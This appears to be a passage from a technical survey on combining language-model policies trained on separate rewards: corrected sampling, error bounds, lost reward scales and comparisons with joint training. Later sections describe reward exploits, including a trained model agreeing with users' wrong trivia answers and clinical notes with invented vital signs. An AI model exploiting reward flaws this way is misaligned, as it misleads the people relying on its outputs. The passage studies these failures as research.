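In the four-response example, the step normaliser is 0.6 after A and 1 everywhere else. Out of 180 samples from the token-by-token product, about 100 begin with A and 80 with B. The weights total 60 for A and 80 for B, so the weighted share of A is 60/140 = 3/7, the correct value. The average weight is 140/180 = 7/9, which is the normalising constant Z. Chan and colleagues prove that, in general, the average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z and the weighted sample converges to the target distribution as the number of samples grows.

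The method also works when the weights on the rewards sum to more than one, although step normalisers can then exceed 1. In the earlier example with two binary digits and a plain sum of rewards, the step normaliser is 1.36 after 0 and 0.64 after 1, which raises the share of 0 from 0.5 to the correct 0.68.

Computing z(h) takes no further calls to the models, but it requires each model's probabilities, not just its logits, because adding a constant to all of a model's logits would change the sum but not the model.

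To produce a single response, a developer can generate M candidates and pick one with probability proportional to its weight. With M = 1, the weight has no effect. In the four-response example, the probability that the response begins with A is 0.56 with one candidate, 0.49 with two and 0.44 with ten, while the correct value is 0.43.

If the reward weights are non-negative and sum to one, exact sampling is also possible. No step normaliser then exceeds 1, so W(y) can serve as an acceptance probability. After each partial response h, the decoder continues with probability z(h) and otherwise restarts from the prompt. Any response it completes is an exact sample from the full-response product. However, this can take many restarts. If the step normaliser is 0.99 at each of 500 tokens, only about one attempt in 150 reaches the end, and the decoder generates about 15,000 tokens on average to obtain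 one 500-token response.

Importance sampling has the same weakness in another form, since a few samples can end up with nearly all the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ_m W_m)² / Σ_m W_m²

The effective sample size equals M when the M weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. In the four-response example it is about 94% of M. But the weight of a complete response is the product of its per-token weights, and Chan and colleagues cite a result that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. If that divergence grows in proportion to length, the number of complete responses that must be sampled and weighted grows exponentially with length.

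### Correcting responses while they grow

Sequential Monte Carlo avoids finishing responses that already have low weights. It keeps a set of partial responses, called particles, and shifts computation towards the more promising ones. Chan and colleagues use it to combine language models. For a weighted product, the algorithm is:

1. Start M particles at the prompt, each with weight 1.
2. Extend every unfinished particle by one token from the token-by-token product, and multiply its weight by the step normaliser for that token.
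3. Compute the effective sample size. If it is below a chosen fraction of M, draw M new particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. Give each the average weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every particle has ended.

The final weighted set approximates the full-response product. With resampling, the estimate of the normalising constant is still unbiased. The weighted set also still converges to the target as the number of particles M grows, but it is only approximate for fixed M.

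Other distributions could supply the tokens in step 2, but Chan and colleagues prove that the token-by-token product minimises the variance of each weight update. This variance is zero because the update is z(h) whichever token the decoder draws. The weights then differ only because the particles have reached different partial responses.

The algorithm can reduce a particle's weight only after the policies start to disagree. In the four-response example, this happens one token after the choice of A. In the "tricky" grid tasks from the previous section, it happens only when the particle reaches the wrong corner. If every particle has gone that way by then, resampling can't recover the better route. Using more particles makes this less likely, but the algorithm would need many of them if an early choice led to a conflict that appeared only hundreds of tokens later.

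### Cost and results

Chan and colleagues' main experiments combined two prompts for the same model, with equal weights and ten particles, on 100 problems per task. None of their experiments combined policies trained on different rewards. They scored each method by the weighted share of its particles that gave a correct answer. The table gives these scores, in per cent, for the better of the two prompts and for the corrected product.

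| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 → 41.2 | 13.6 → 15.8 | 26.2 → 28.5 |
| Database queries | 36.9 → 41.9 | 54.5 → 56.2 | 36.4 → 35.7 |
| Structured data (JSON) | 86.1 → 88.9 | 95.9 → 95.5 | 87.8 → 87.1 |
| School mathematics | 73.6 → 78.1 | 84.8 → 77.2 | 15.4 → 33.1 |
| Multiple choice | 58.3 → 54.5 | 73.3 → 72.8 | 77.2 → 75.3 |

The product beat the better prompt in eight of the fifteen cases. These figures mix the benefit of combining prompts with the benefit of sampling the combination correctly. For Phi-4 on word sorting, the uncorrected token-by-token product scored 26.2, no better than the best single prompt. The whole gain of 2.3 points there came from the correction, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

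Across their tasks, accuracy for products tended to rise over the first few particles and stayed level beyond ten. Runs that approximated the product more closely also tended to be more accurate. Resampling made little difference in tests that combined prompts by taking the minimum of their probabilities. With ten particles, changing the resampling threshold or never resampling changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points. The researchers conclude that most of the improvement came from the importance weights. Longer responses might depend more on resampling because their weights have more time to diverge.

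The running times, on a task with short structured outputs, were as follows.

| Seconds per problem | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Token-by-token product | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 particles | 4.62 | 4.86 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 75 particles | 19.54 | 26.24 |

Sampling with ten particles took only a little over twice as long as sampling from the uncorrected product, because the hardware can extend the particles in parallel. It took 14 to 18 times as long as sampling from a single model. Models that divide text into different tokens take far longer to combine, because the algorithm must then work byte by byte, which took 76 to 155 seconds per problem. Policies trained from the same reference normally share a vocabulary, so they avoid this slowdown.

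### Predicting the reward of a partial response

A developer who has the reward functions can also leave the reference policy untrained and steer it with a prefix scorer, a network that predicts how well a partial response will turn out. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train such a network to estimate

U(h) = E_ref[ r(x, y) | h ]

This is the plain average reward of the reference policy's continuations of h. They describe two ways to train it. One generates responses with the reference policy and fits the score of every partial response to the reward that the finished response received. The other uses the fact that U(h) is the average of U(ha) over the reference policy's next tokens, so it can learn from responses that some other model wrote. At each step, the decoder then samples from

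π(a|h) ∝ π_ref(a|h) · exp( U(ha)/β )

where Mudgal and colleagues write λ for 1/β.

Averages are linear in the reward, unlike soft values. If U₁ and U₂ are exact for r₁ and r₂, then w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ is exact for w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, for any weights, including negative ones. Developers can therefore train one scorer per reward and take a weighted sum of their outputs without introducing further error.

The resulting policy has a different goal, however. At each partial response it maximises

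E_π[ U(ha) ] − U(h) − β · KL( π(·|h) || π_ref(·|h) )

This is the expected gain from choosing one token well and then letting the reference policy finish, minus a penalty for that token alone. But the steered policy also chooses the later tokens, and chooses them better than the reference would. An opening that can lead to very good or very bad endings is therefore worth more than its average reward under the reference. The soft value includes this difference, and exceeds U(h) by roughly the variance of the reward over continuations, divided by 2β. Mudgal and colleagues note that their per-token formulation is more restrictive than the usual objective over whole responses.

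In the four-response example, the prefix scorers give the correct probability of A, 3/7, for the equal average of the two rewards, because both continuations of A have the same combined reward, as do both continuations of B. The token-by-token product gives 5/9. For r₁ alone, the token-by-token product is π₁, which correctly starts with A with probability 5/9. The scorer gives 3/7 because it values A at log 3, the average of log 9 and log 1, and B at log 4. In the case where it is wrong, each method falls about 0.032 short of the optimum on the full objective. Prefix scorers should do best when β is large compared with the spread of rewards among continuations, since the variance term is then small.

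The two approaches can also work together. Sequential Monte Carlo handles late conflicts poorly, but a scorer that estimates the soft value of the combined reward could reduce a particle's weight before the conflict arrives. Chan and colleagues describe 2024 work by Zhao and co-authors that trains such scorers, called twist functions, for a single language model. Errors in a scorer make the sampler less efficient, but the importance weights still lead to the right distribution with enough particles, as long as the scorer rules out no possible response. The divergence correction that Hunt and colleagues trained for robots estimates the same missing quantity and could in principle serve as a scorer for products of policies.

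### How far apart the two products are

The gap is large in the GPT-2 example from the previous section, with its prompts about a favourite physicist and a favourite author. Chan and colleagues compared the probabilities of 200 completions under each product with their probabilities under a single prompt that asked for someone who is both. We would expect the product to agree with the combined prompt, and the correlation was 0.958 for the full-response product. For the token-by-token product it was 0.090, too weak to distinguish from chance. The gap may be smaller for policies trained from one reference, because they may continue a text in much the same way, whereas these two prompts lead to mostly different names.

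Hamidieh and colleagues measured the gap for policies of this second kind. Each policy is a version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, trained by reinforcement learning on one reward that a program can compute from the text, such as vocabulary diversity, formality or readability. They tested mixtures of two, four and eight of these rewards, each with the overall strength γ set to 1 and to a larger value chosen to compensate for a training method that discards the scale of the rewards.

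For each setting, they sampled 64 responses of up to 96 tokens to each of 16 prompts from the token-by-token product. They then weighted each response by the product of its step normalisers to get estimates for the full-response product. They compared both products with a policy trained jointly for the same combined reward. In the table's two distance columns, 0 means a perfect match with that policy, and 1 means a KL divergence as large as the reference policy's.

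| Policies | γ | Distance, token-by-token | Distance, full-response | Change in reward | KL between the products (nats) | Effective share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | +0.02 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.02 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 0.19 | 0.30 | +0.02 | 1.48 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.61 | −0.03 | 1.59 | 0.21 |
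| 8 | 2.00 | 0.51 | 0.76 | −0.03 | 2.72 | 0.11 |

The KL divergence rises from 0.62 to 2.72 nats, and the effective share of samples falls from 0.53 to 0.11. Part of this change comes from the higher strength. With γ fixed at 1, going from two policies to eight raises the divergence only to 1.59 and lowers the effective share only to 0.21. In the last row, 64 samples give an effective sample size of about seven.

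So the two products are clearly different distributions, yet the correction changed the combined reward by at most 0.03, where each separate reward has a standard deviation of 1. It also moved the result away from the jointly trained policy in all six settings, significantly in five. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that normalising at every token isn't what limits their method on this set of policies.

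That conclusion seems right for these policies, but the short responses and the choice of rewards probably favour the token-by-token product. If the policies kept disagreeing at the rate in the last row, about 0.028 nats per token, a 1,000-token response would have a divergence of about 28 nats, and importance weighting would fail with any practical number of samples. The rewards measure properties that are spread through a text. A response can use formal words or short sentences whatever its first few tokens are, so few openings commit it to satisfying one reward at the expense of another, and the step normalisers then have little effect on the reward. A reward for solving a problem correctly could behave differently, because an early choice of method may decide the outcome.

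The estimates for the full-response product become less reliable as the effective sample size falls. Weighting can only redistribute probability among the responses that the decoder produced. If the full-response product favours a response that the token-by-token product almost never generates, 64 samples will usually miss it, and the measured difference in reward could be too small. This matters most in the rows with the largest gaps.

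Distance from the jointly trained policy is also an imperfect test of which product is better. The full-response product is optimal for the separate policies' implicit rewards. The jointly trained policy was trained on the intended combination of rewards, but for only 28 update steps, so it may not be close to its optimum. If the separate and joint policies all stopped training early, an approximate product could be closer to the joint policy than the exact product is, because the approximation's errors happen to resemble the joint policy's. The token-by-token product was still the better choice here for predicting what such a training run would produce, and it took less computation.

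### A check on computer programs

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) tested the correction on a related product with longer and more demanding outputs. The method runs a reasoning model on a problem several times independently. It then generates one final answer token by token, multiplying the next-token probabilities the model gives after each working. All the distributions come from the same model, so there are no separate rewards and no reference policy to divide out. But the step normalisers arise in the same way, and the same weights correct for them.

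The test used Qwen3-8B on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with four workings per product. The researchers compared the plain token-by-token answer with the answer from eight particles, which were resampled whenever the effective sample size fell below half. Resampling happened 2.74 times per problem on average, so the weights varied a good deal. Both methods produced an extractable Python program for 62 problems. Of these pairs, 41 were identical and 15 differed only in variable names or imports. The researchers read the other six pairs and judged that the two programs in each implemented the same logic.

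These programs suggest that a low effective sample size can reflect differences in wording that don't affect whether the answer works. But the product covers only the final answer, and the model may have already settled on an algorithm in its workings. Multiplying four distributions without taking a root also concentrates probability on answers that are likely under all four, which leaves less for a correction to change. With separately aligned policies, the product usually applies from the first token of the response, so it also affects the choice of approach.

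## What errors in the separately trained policies do to the combination

The full-response product is exactly optimal for the weighted sum of the policies' implicit rewards, so training errors change the reward that the combination optimises. The damage depends on how much this reward differs from the one the developer intended.

Let π_i* be the tilted policy for the intended reward r_i, and let π_i be the policy that training actually produced. The error of policy i on a response is

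δ_i(y) = log π_i(y|x) − log π_i*(y|x)

so its implicit reward is r_i + βδ_i, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. In the product, the errors add with the same weights as the rewards. Write Δ = Σ_i w_iδ_i for the total error, π* for the product of the exact policies and π_prod for the product of the trained ones. Then

π_prod(y|x) = π*(y|x) · exp(Δ(y)) / E_π*[ exp(Δ) ]

KL(π_prod || π*) = E_prod[ Δ ] + log E_prod[ exp(−Δ) ]

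where E_prod is the average over responses drawn from π_prod. An error that is the same for every response cancels. When the errors are small, the divergence is about half the variance of Δ under π_prod, and multiplying it by β gives the loss on the combined objective. A decoder that normalises at every token adds its own error to this one.

### Two bounds

Hamidieh and colleagues' bound of ε²/(2β²) for non-linear rewards also applies here, with ε as the largest gap between the combined implicit reward and the intended one, up to a shift for each prompt. They also prove a simpler bound. Replacing one reward with the other changes any policy's score by at most ε. The product has the highest score under the implicit reward. Switching to the intended reward can change its score and that of the best policy, π*, by at most ε each, so the product falls short of π* by at most 2ε. Its divergence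 from π* is therefore at most 2ε/β. This bound is weaker than the first when ε is below 4β. For ε = β/2, it is 1 nat, while the first is 0.125 nats.

Shi and colleagues bound the loss caused by errors in the policies when the weights are non-negative and sum to one. They assume that each policy's log-probability is within L of its exact optimum's on every response, and that KL(π_ref || π_i) and KL(π_ref || π_i*) are at most C for every policy and prompt. In their proof, they measure the loss as a KL divergence and show that it is at most 2 · exp(C) · L, so the loss on J is at most 2β · exp(C) · L.

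The factor exp(C) can be large, because C bounds a divergence over whole responses, and C = 5 already makes exp(C) about 148. Shi and colleagues nevertheless regard C as a small constant, because developers limit how far a policy drifts and often stop training early. The assumption about C is unnecessary when the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The assumption about L then keeps Δ between −L and L by itself, so Hamidieh and colleagues' argument gives bounds of 2L and L²/2 without the factor exp(C).

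Both papers' assumptions are hard to satisfy because they require the error to be bounded for every possible response. If a policy's log-probability is off by 0.01 at each token, always in the same direction, the error after 500 tokens is 5, and the tighter of the two bounds allows a divergence of 10 nats. Training also gives no direct information about responses it never samples, and the error on those may be much larger.

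### How the weights magnify errors

Suppose each policy's error has the same variance under π_prod. The next table shows the variance of the total error Δ, as a multiple of that variance, for three sets of weights.

| Weights | Uncorrelated errors | Identical errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ on each of four policies | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 on each of four policies | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 and −4 | 41 | 1 | 81 |

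The multiples are Σw_i² for uncorrelated errors, (Σw_i)² for identical ones and (Σ|w_i|)² in the worst case. Averaging reduces errors specific to each policy but leaves shared errors unchanged, while a plain sum magnifies both. When the weights have opposite signs, shared errors largely cancel, and the main risk is the errors that the policies don't share.

In Shi and colleagues' experiment with negative weights, the helpfulness score rose from 7.28 with weights of 1 and 0 to 8.68 with weights of 4 and −3. It then fell to 7.49 with weights of 5 and −4, even though the first weight, which applies to the policy tuned for better answers, had increased. The harmlessness score fell at every step, from −8.26 to −14.88. Magnified errors in the separately trained policies could explain the loss of helpfulness, but the exact optimum might also give up some helpfulness to become more harmful. Each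 score comes from only 200 prompts.

### Why a small average error is not enough

A developer who checks each policy separately would probably measure its average error, for instance its divergence from the exact optimum. A policy can have a very small average error and still spoil the combination. For example, suppose two rewards rank three possible responses in opposite orders, so that y₁ is best for the first reward, y₃ is best for the second, and y₂ is a compromise. With equal weights, the products are as follows.

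| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact policy π₁* | 0.9899 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| Exact policy π₂* | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.9899 |
| Product of the exact policies | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.333 |
| Product if π₁ gives y₂ too little | 0.433 | 0.137 | 0.431 |
| Product if both policies do | 0.476 | 0.048 | 0.476 |

In the fourth row, the trained π₁ is (0.9989, 0.001, 0.0001). Its divergence from π₁* is only about 0.007 nats, and the divergence in the other direction is about 0.014. But the compromise's probability in the product falls from 0.33 to 0.14, and the product's divergence from the exact combination is about 0.10 nats, 15 times π₁'s divergence from π₁*. If π₂ has the mirror-image error, the compromise's probability falls to 0.05 and the product's divergence rises to 0.25 nats.

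The policy π₁ gives y₂ a tenth of the probability it should. This barely changes its KL divergence, which is an average over the policy's own responses, because only one in a thousand of them is y₂. The product of the two policies gives y₂ far more probability, because y₁ and y₃ are each nearly impossible under one of them. The error therefore affects a large part of the combined distribution, even though y₂ hardly mattered in either policy.

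Reinforcement learning is prone to this kind of error because each policy learns from its own samples. Hamidieh and colleagues trained one of their sets of policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt, eight in their case, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A response with probability 0.01 has about an 8% chance of appearing among eight samples, and one with probability 0.001 has less than a 1% chance. If each response had its own adjustable logit, the expected update to that logit would be proportional to the response's current probability, so a response that has become too rare would recover slowly.

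Training on responses from the reference policy avoids part of this problem. If π_ref gave the three responses equal probability, y₂ would make up a third of the training data for both policies. But these data would contain few examples of any response that is rare under π_ref and becomes common only after training.

The error can grow when the network can't represent the exact optimal policy. In Dymetman's example, the narrower policy was correct 5 percentage points more often than the varied one. That advantage outweighs an extra KL divergence from the reference of up to 0.05/β, or 5 nats at β = 0.01. Such a network may therefore score higher on the regularised objective if it stops producing many good responses, including those to which the other policies would also have given high probability.

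### Measuring the error on the right responses

A theorem from Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, makes the dependence on samples precise. They study training on an inexpensive judge, such as a language model, that stands in for human ratings. They bound the loss by the variance of the judge's error on some set of test responses, multiplied by a coverage factor. Applied to the product of policies, with test responses drawn from a distribution ρ, their bound is

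KL(π_prod || π*) ≤ ½ · K · Var_ρ(Δ)

The coverage factor K is the largest ratio of a response's probability under any policy in a set to its probability under ρ. The set contains π_prod, π* and the tilted policies for every reward that interpolates between theirs.

When only π₁ has the error and the test responses come from π₁, the variance of Δ is 0.0013, but K is about 4,300 because y₃ has probability 0.43 in the product and 0.0001 under π₁. The bound is then 2.9 nats, which is too loose to be useful when the true value is 0.10. Drawing half the test responses from each policy reduces K to about 61 and the bound to 0.22. Samples from the combination itself would cover the relevant responses even better, and a developer can draw them before deployment.

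### Different references and different penalties

The product rule also assumes that all the policies started from the same reference. Suppose instead that π_i is the tilted policy for r_i with its own reference ρ_i. Its log-ratio against π_ref then corresponds to the reward

r_i + β log(ρ_i/π_ref)

If ρ_i makes some response 20 times as likely as π_ref does, relative to the other responses, a weight of 1 on π_i makes it 20 times too likely in the product. A developer who still has all the starting models can remove the error by dividing each policy by its own reference, as in proxy-tuning:

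π* ∝ π_ref · Π_i (π_i/ρ_i)^(w_i)

When the weights sum to one, developers often multiply the policies and leave the references out. With different references, the result is

Π_i π_i^(w_i) ∝ [ Π_i ρ_i^(w_i) ] · exp( Σ_i w_i r_i/β )

When the policies were trained from different starting models, the combined policy is still exactly optimal for the intended reward, but the KL penalty measures drift from a geometric mean of those models. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the mean is a good model.

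Shi and colleagues combined three such models from the open TÜLU 2 family. One had 7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on code. The other two had 13 billion and were tuned with DPO, one for safety and one for general quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the combination scored 45.1 on a programming benchmark, compared with 41.7 for the code model alone. With nearly equal weights it scored 22.0, lower than all three separate models, although it beat them all on a reasoning benchmark. A combination can be useful when the references differ, but a developer has to test each set of weights.

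A researcher may also change the reference on purpose. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes training against a tempered reference, which is π_ref raised to a power α. The log-ratio of the resulting policy to the ordinary reference has an extra term, (α − 1) log π_ref. With α = 2 and a weight of 1, the combination includes π_ref twice, as it does when two policies are multiplied without dividing by π_ref.

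*SAGE* (2026) lists recent methods that change the KL penalty itself by removing it, reversing its direction, replacing it with another f-divergence or varying its strength during training. If policy π_i is trained with the forward KL penalty, its reward equals −β · π_ref/π_i up to a constant, so its log-ratio, log(π_i/π_ref), is not proportional to the reward. Multiplying it with policies trained with the usual reverse KL penalty is exact only for the distorted reward implied by its log-ratio, not for the intended one.

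### No penalty, or training that stops early

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy no longer determines the reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that, when responses are simply correct or incorrect, every distribution over the correct ones is optimal. The odds between two correct responses then depend on how training went, but they enter the product of the policies as if they reflected a difference in reward.

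When training has no KL penalty towards π_ref, stopping early can limit how far the policy moves from it. Suppose training starts from π_ref and consists of ideal steps, each maximising expected reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the previous policy. By the same argument as for training on one reward after another, the policy after k steps is proportional to π_ref · exp(kηr). This is the tilted policy with β = 1/(kη), so taking more steps has the same effect as lowering β.

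If the objective also contains the usual KL penalty, early stopping gives a tilted policy that is optimal for some fraction f_i of the intended reward r_i. The product is then optimal for Σ_i w_i f_i r_i. If the fraction is 90% for one policy and 30% for another, then with equal weights the first reward counts three times as much as the second. A developer who knew both fractions could correct the weights, as they could for policies trained with different values of β.

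Ordinary gradient training doesn't follow these ideal steps. Suppose π_ref gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 to two correct responses and 0.6 to an incorrect one. A tilted policy would keep the odds between the correct responses at 3 to 1 for any β. If each response has its own logit and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward without a penalty, the more common correct response gains faster. The odds reach about 8 to 1 when the policy is correct 90% of the time, and 24 to 1 at 99%. Rewards inferred from the log-ratios would then be higher for the first response than for the second, although both true rewards are 1.

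*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have found such narrowing in several domains, where learned policies often concentrate on a few of many equally rewarded solutions. This especially harms a combination if the policies concentrate on different solutions. Each policy may be almost perfectly correct while their product gives little probability to an answer that is correct under both rewards.

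### Lost reward scales

Some training methods discard the size of reward differences. GRPO, in its usual form, divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, so multiplying a reward by 10 leaves the updates unchanged. The standard deviation also varies between prompts. For a reward of 1 or 0, it is 0.5 on a problem that the policy solves half the time and about 0.1 on one that it solves 99% of the time. After the division, the reward gap between right and wrong answers is 2 on the first problem and about 10 on the second, as if β were five times smaller on the second.

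DPO learns only from which response won each comparison. Human judgements still carry some information about the scale of the reward, because people disagree more often about responses of similar quality. Hamidieh and colleagues ranked their pairs with a program that always prefers the response with the higher reward, so narrow and large wins produce the same data. If a policy can fit all these comparisons, making its log-ratios larger always reduces the DPO loss, and their final size depends mainly on when training stops.

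Joint training on the combined reward discards the scale in the same way. The weighted average of several log-ratios doesn't, so a combination moves less far from the reference than the jointly trained policy. Hamidieh and colleagues correct this with the overall strength γ on the weighted log-ratios. To derive γ, suppose that all the rewards have the same standard deviation s within a prompt, and that each policy is exactly optimal for r_i/s. Its log-ratio is then

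φ_i = r_i/(βs) + a term that depends only on x

Let s_r be the standard deviation of the combined reward r = Σ_i w_i r_i. The jointly trained policy is optimal for r/s_r, while the combination is optimal for γr/s. The two agree if

γ = s/s_r

The policies themselves reveal this ratio. Each φ_i has variance 1/β², and Σ_i w_iφ_i has variance s_r²/(β²s²). After rescaling the weights so that their absolute values sum to one, we get

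γ = √[ Σ_i |w_i| Var(φ_i) / Var( Σ_i w_iφ_i ) ]

The unknown β cancels, and Hamidieh and colleagues estimate the variances on responses from the reference model, after subtracting each prompt's average. The calculation therefore needs neither the rewards nor a new training run.

If all the policies have the same log-ratios, γ is 1. If n policies have uncorrelated log-ratios of equal size and equal weights, γ is √n, because independent changes partly cancel in the average. For eight policies, √n is about 2.83. In Hamidieh and colleagues' test of an eight-reward mixture, γ was 2.00, which would correspond to an average correlation of about 0.14 if the weights were equal. They describe a second method, which raises γ until the combination's responses are as unlikely under the reference model as those of the separate policies are on average.

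Scaling up the log-ratios also scales up their errors. If n policies have uncorrelated errors, averaging their log-ratios divides the error variance by n, but scaling the average by γ = √n multiplies the variance by n. The combination then has the same error variance as a single policy.

This value of γ predicts what the same training method would do with the combined reward. When the original rewards differ in scale, it doesn't recover their optimum, which is a separate aim. For example, if r₁ has a standard deviation of 1, r₂ has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the developer wants their plain sum, equal exponents would give r₂ ten times its intended influence, because normalisation makes the two policies' log-ratios equally strong. The correct exponents are w_i s_i, here 1 and 0.1. Hamidieh and colleagues avoid most of this problem by standardising the rewards before training. Their policies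 trained on reward models with proximal policy optimisation, an older reinforcement-learning method, keep the scale and need no correction.

### Rare exploits

The average error can also be small even when the error on a few responses is enormous. Before using a combination to predict the result of training on a new reward, Hamidieh and colleagues compute a coverage score (unrelated to the coverage factor K). The score is the share of the reward's variance that the policies' log-ratios explain on a set of sample responses. They warn that the samples may not include a rare response that exploits a flaw in the reward.

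Suppose the combination produces such an exploit once in a thousand responses, and the new reward exceeds the combined implicit reward by 10β on the exploit and equals it elsewhere. The exact optimum would produce the exploit about 96% of the time. The combination's divergence from that optimum is 3.1 nats, but the variance-based approximation gives only 0.05. A sample of 500 responses has a 61% chance of missing the exploit, and the coverage score would then be perfect.

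This failure is serious for a developer who wants to preview a reward before training on it, because the preview would show a well-behaved model. But a developer who plans to deploy the combination might prefer it to the true optimum. Hamidieh and colleagues haven't tested whether their method predicts rare failures of this kind.

Combining policies can amplify an exploit or remove it, depending on whether the reward models make the same errors. Suppose two reward models both overrate the same bad responses by 4β and rate all other responses equally. If these bad responses make up 0.1% of the reference policy's output, they make up about 5% of each trained policy's output. An equal average of the two policies keeps the share at 5%, but combining them to match the sum of the rewards raises it to 75%. If one reward model instead penalises the bad responses by 4β, the two errors cancel and the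 share returns to 0.1%.

Dandapanthula and colleagues show how hard it is to find such flaws by checking typical outputs. In one experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The untrained model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Tilting it towards the judge, at a strength corresponding to β = 0.25, raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labelled answers from the untrained model left the error rate above 33%, because nearly all the labelled answers were correct.

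Their remedy is to label samples from what they call an envelope, a distribution that gives each response a probability proportional to the highest probability it has under any tilted policy for a reward close to the judge's. With 256 samples labelled this way, the error fell to 2.1%.

A second experiment trained a small model to write clinical notes, using a judge that favoured complete documentation. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After training, the share was 19.8% when the researchers had revised the judge using eight notes from the untrained model, and 1.0% when the eight notes came from the envelope. Another language model checked the notes in place of a physician, so the figures depend on its judgement. Both experiments involve a single policy, but the same kind of check could apply to a product of policies, which is also a tilted version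 of the reference.

### When the exact optimum is itself concentrated

Better training would not remove the problem of rare compromises. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that at common settings the optimal policy itself tends to put most of its probability on a single group of high-reward responses. This can happen when β is small. At β = 0.01, a reward difference of 0.1 between two responses multiplies their odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. It can also happen when all correct answers have the same reward, because the optimal policy then keeps the reference policy's odds between them. If one correct answer was a thousand times as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards.

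Responses that should have substantial probability in the combination may therefore be missing from every training run. In the three-response example, suppose that π_ref gives all three responses equal probability and that β is halved. The exact policies π₁* and π₂* now give the compromise a probability of about 0.0001 instead of 0.01, while its probability under the exact product hardly changes, at about 0.34. Each training run then has to learn the right probability for a response that it would sample about once in 10,000 attempts.

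GX-Chen and colleagues propose rescaling the rewards so that the optimal policy gives substantial probability to all the high-reward groups. In their experiments, this made language models and models that generate chemical structures perform better and produce more varied outputs. Rescaling might also make policies easier to combine, because each policy's samples would include more of the responses they share. But the product would then be optimal for the sum of the rescaled rewards, which may rank responses differently from the sum of the original rewards.

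Training may end long before a policy becomes as concentrated as its exact optimum. Hamidieh and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 100 steps on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.01. The exact optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰, so it would almost always solve even a problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts. Such a short run can't be expected to come near that. The separate policies and the jointly trained one are then all far from their optima, and a combination of the separate policies may match the joint policy closely even though neither is close to π*.

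## How closely combined policies match policies trained on the combined reward

Since neither the separate policies nor the jointly trained one reaches its exact optimum, only experiments can show how well a combination matches joint training. Average reward is the easiest measure to compare, but policies with equal average rewards can behave differently. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A policy that always gives the second response has an average reward of 1, and so does a policy that gives the first and third equally often, yet the two policies never give the same response. A stricter test compares the probabilities that the policies assign to the same text.

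### The first comparisons, in 2024

Liu and colleagues realigned a single policy by changing β after training, then trained new policies at the same values of β for comparison. In their simplest test, the model T5-small summarised articles, with a reward of 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for all others. The realigned and retrained policies earned similar rewards at each value of β, and their summaries had similar distributions of length. Similar length distributions are stronger evidence of a match than similar average rewards, but length is only one property of the text. A policy can also earn this reward by copying the article and stopping at the right length, and the overall quality of the summaries fell as the length reward rose.

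Their second test used a larger T5 model, Reddit posts and a reward learned from human preferences. They trained one policy at β = 0.1 and realigned it to values from 0.2 down to 0.01. Another language model, PaLM 2, then judged pairs of summaries for 1,000 posts. The realigned and retrained policies had similar win rates, even when β was far below 0.1, and both sets of results showed that β = 0.1 kept the policy too close to the reference. Win rates, like rewards, measure quality, so this test doesn't show whether the policies have the same distribution. Liu and colleagues suggest using realignment to find promising values of β, then retraining only at those.

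Shi and colleagues combined 7-billion-parameter language model policies trained for different rewards. For summaries, they trained one policy for quality and another for faithfulness, and tried 11 sets of weights. The combinations generally achieved better trade-offs between the two rewards than joint training. For a chat assistant, they trained policies for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The combination did worse than joint training when balancing harmlessness and humour. In a third test, with DPO policies for better and safer answers, the combination did slightly worse than a joint method based on DPO.

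These results cover only reward. Shi and colleagues picked the most likely token at each step, which gives one response per prompt instead of a distribution, so they could not measure the KL divergence from the reference. They printed sample responses to show that the text had not drifted far. The missing measurement matters most where the combination earned a higher reward than joint training. An exact combination can only equal the exact joint optimum on the full objective, so a higher reward means either that joint training did not reach its optimum or that the combination moved further from the reference.

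### Averaging parameters

Parameter averaging takes a weighted average of the trained networks' parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses the result as a single model. The networks must share an architecture and a starting point, but running the averaged model takes no more compute than running one policy.

In Shi and colleagues' tests, combining probabilities beat averaging parameters on every pair of assistant rewards. With all three rewards weighted equally, combining probabilities gave a 12.8% higher overall reward. The percentage is less meaningful than the direction of the difference, because a learned reward has no natural zero and adding a constant to it would change the percentage.

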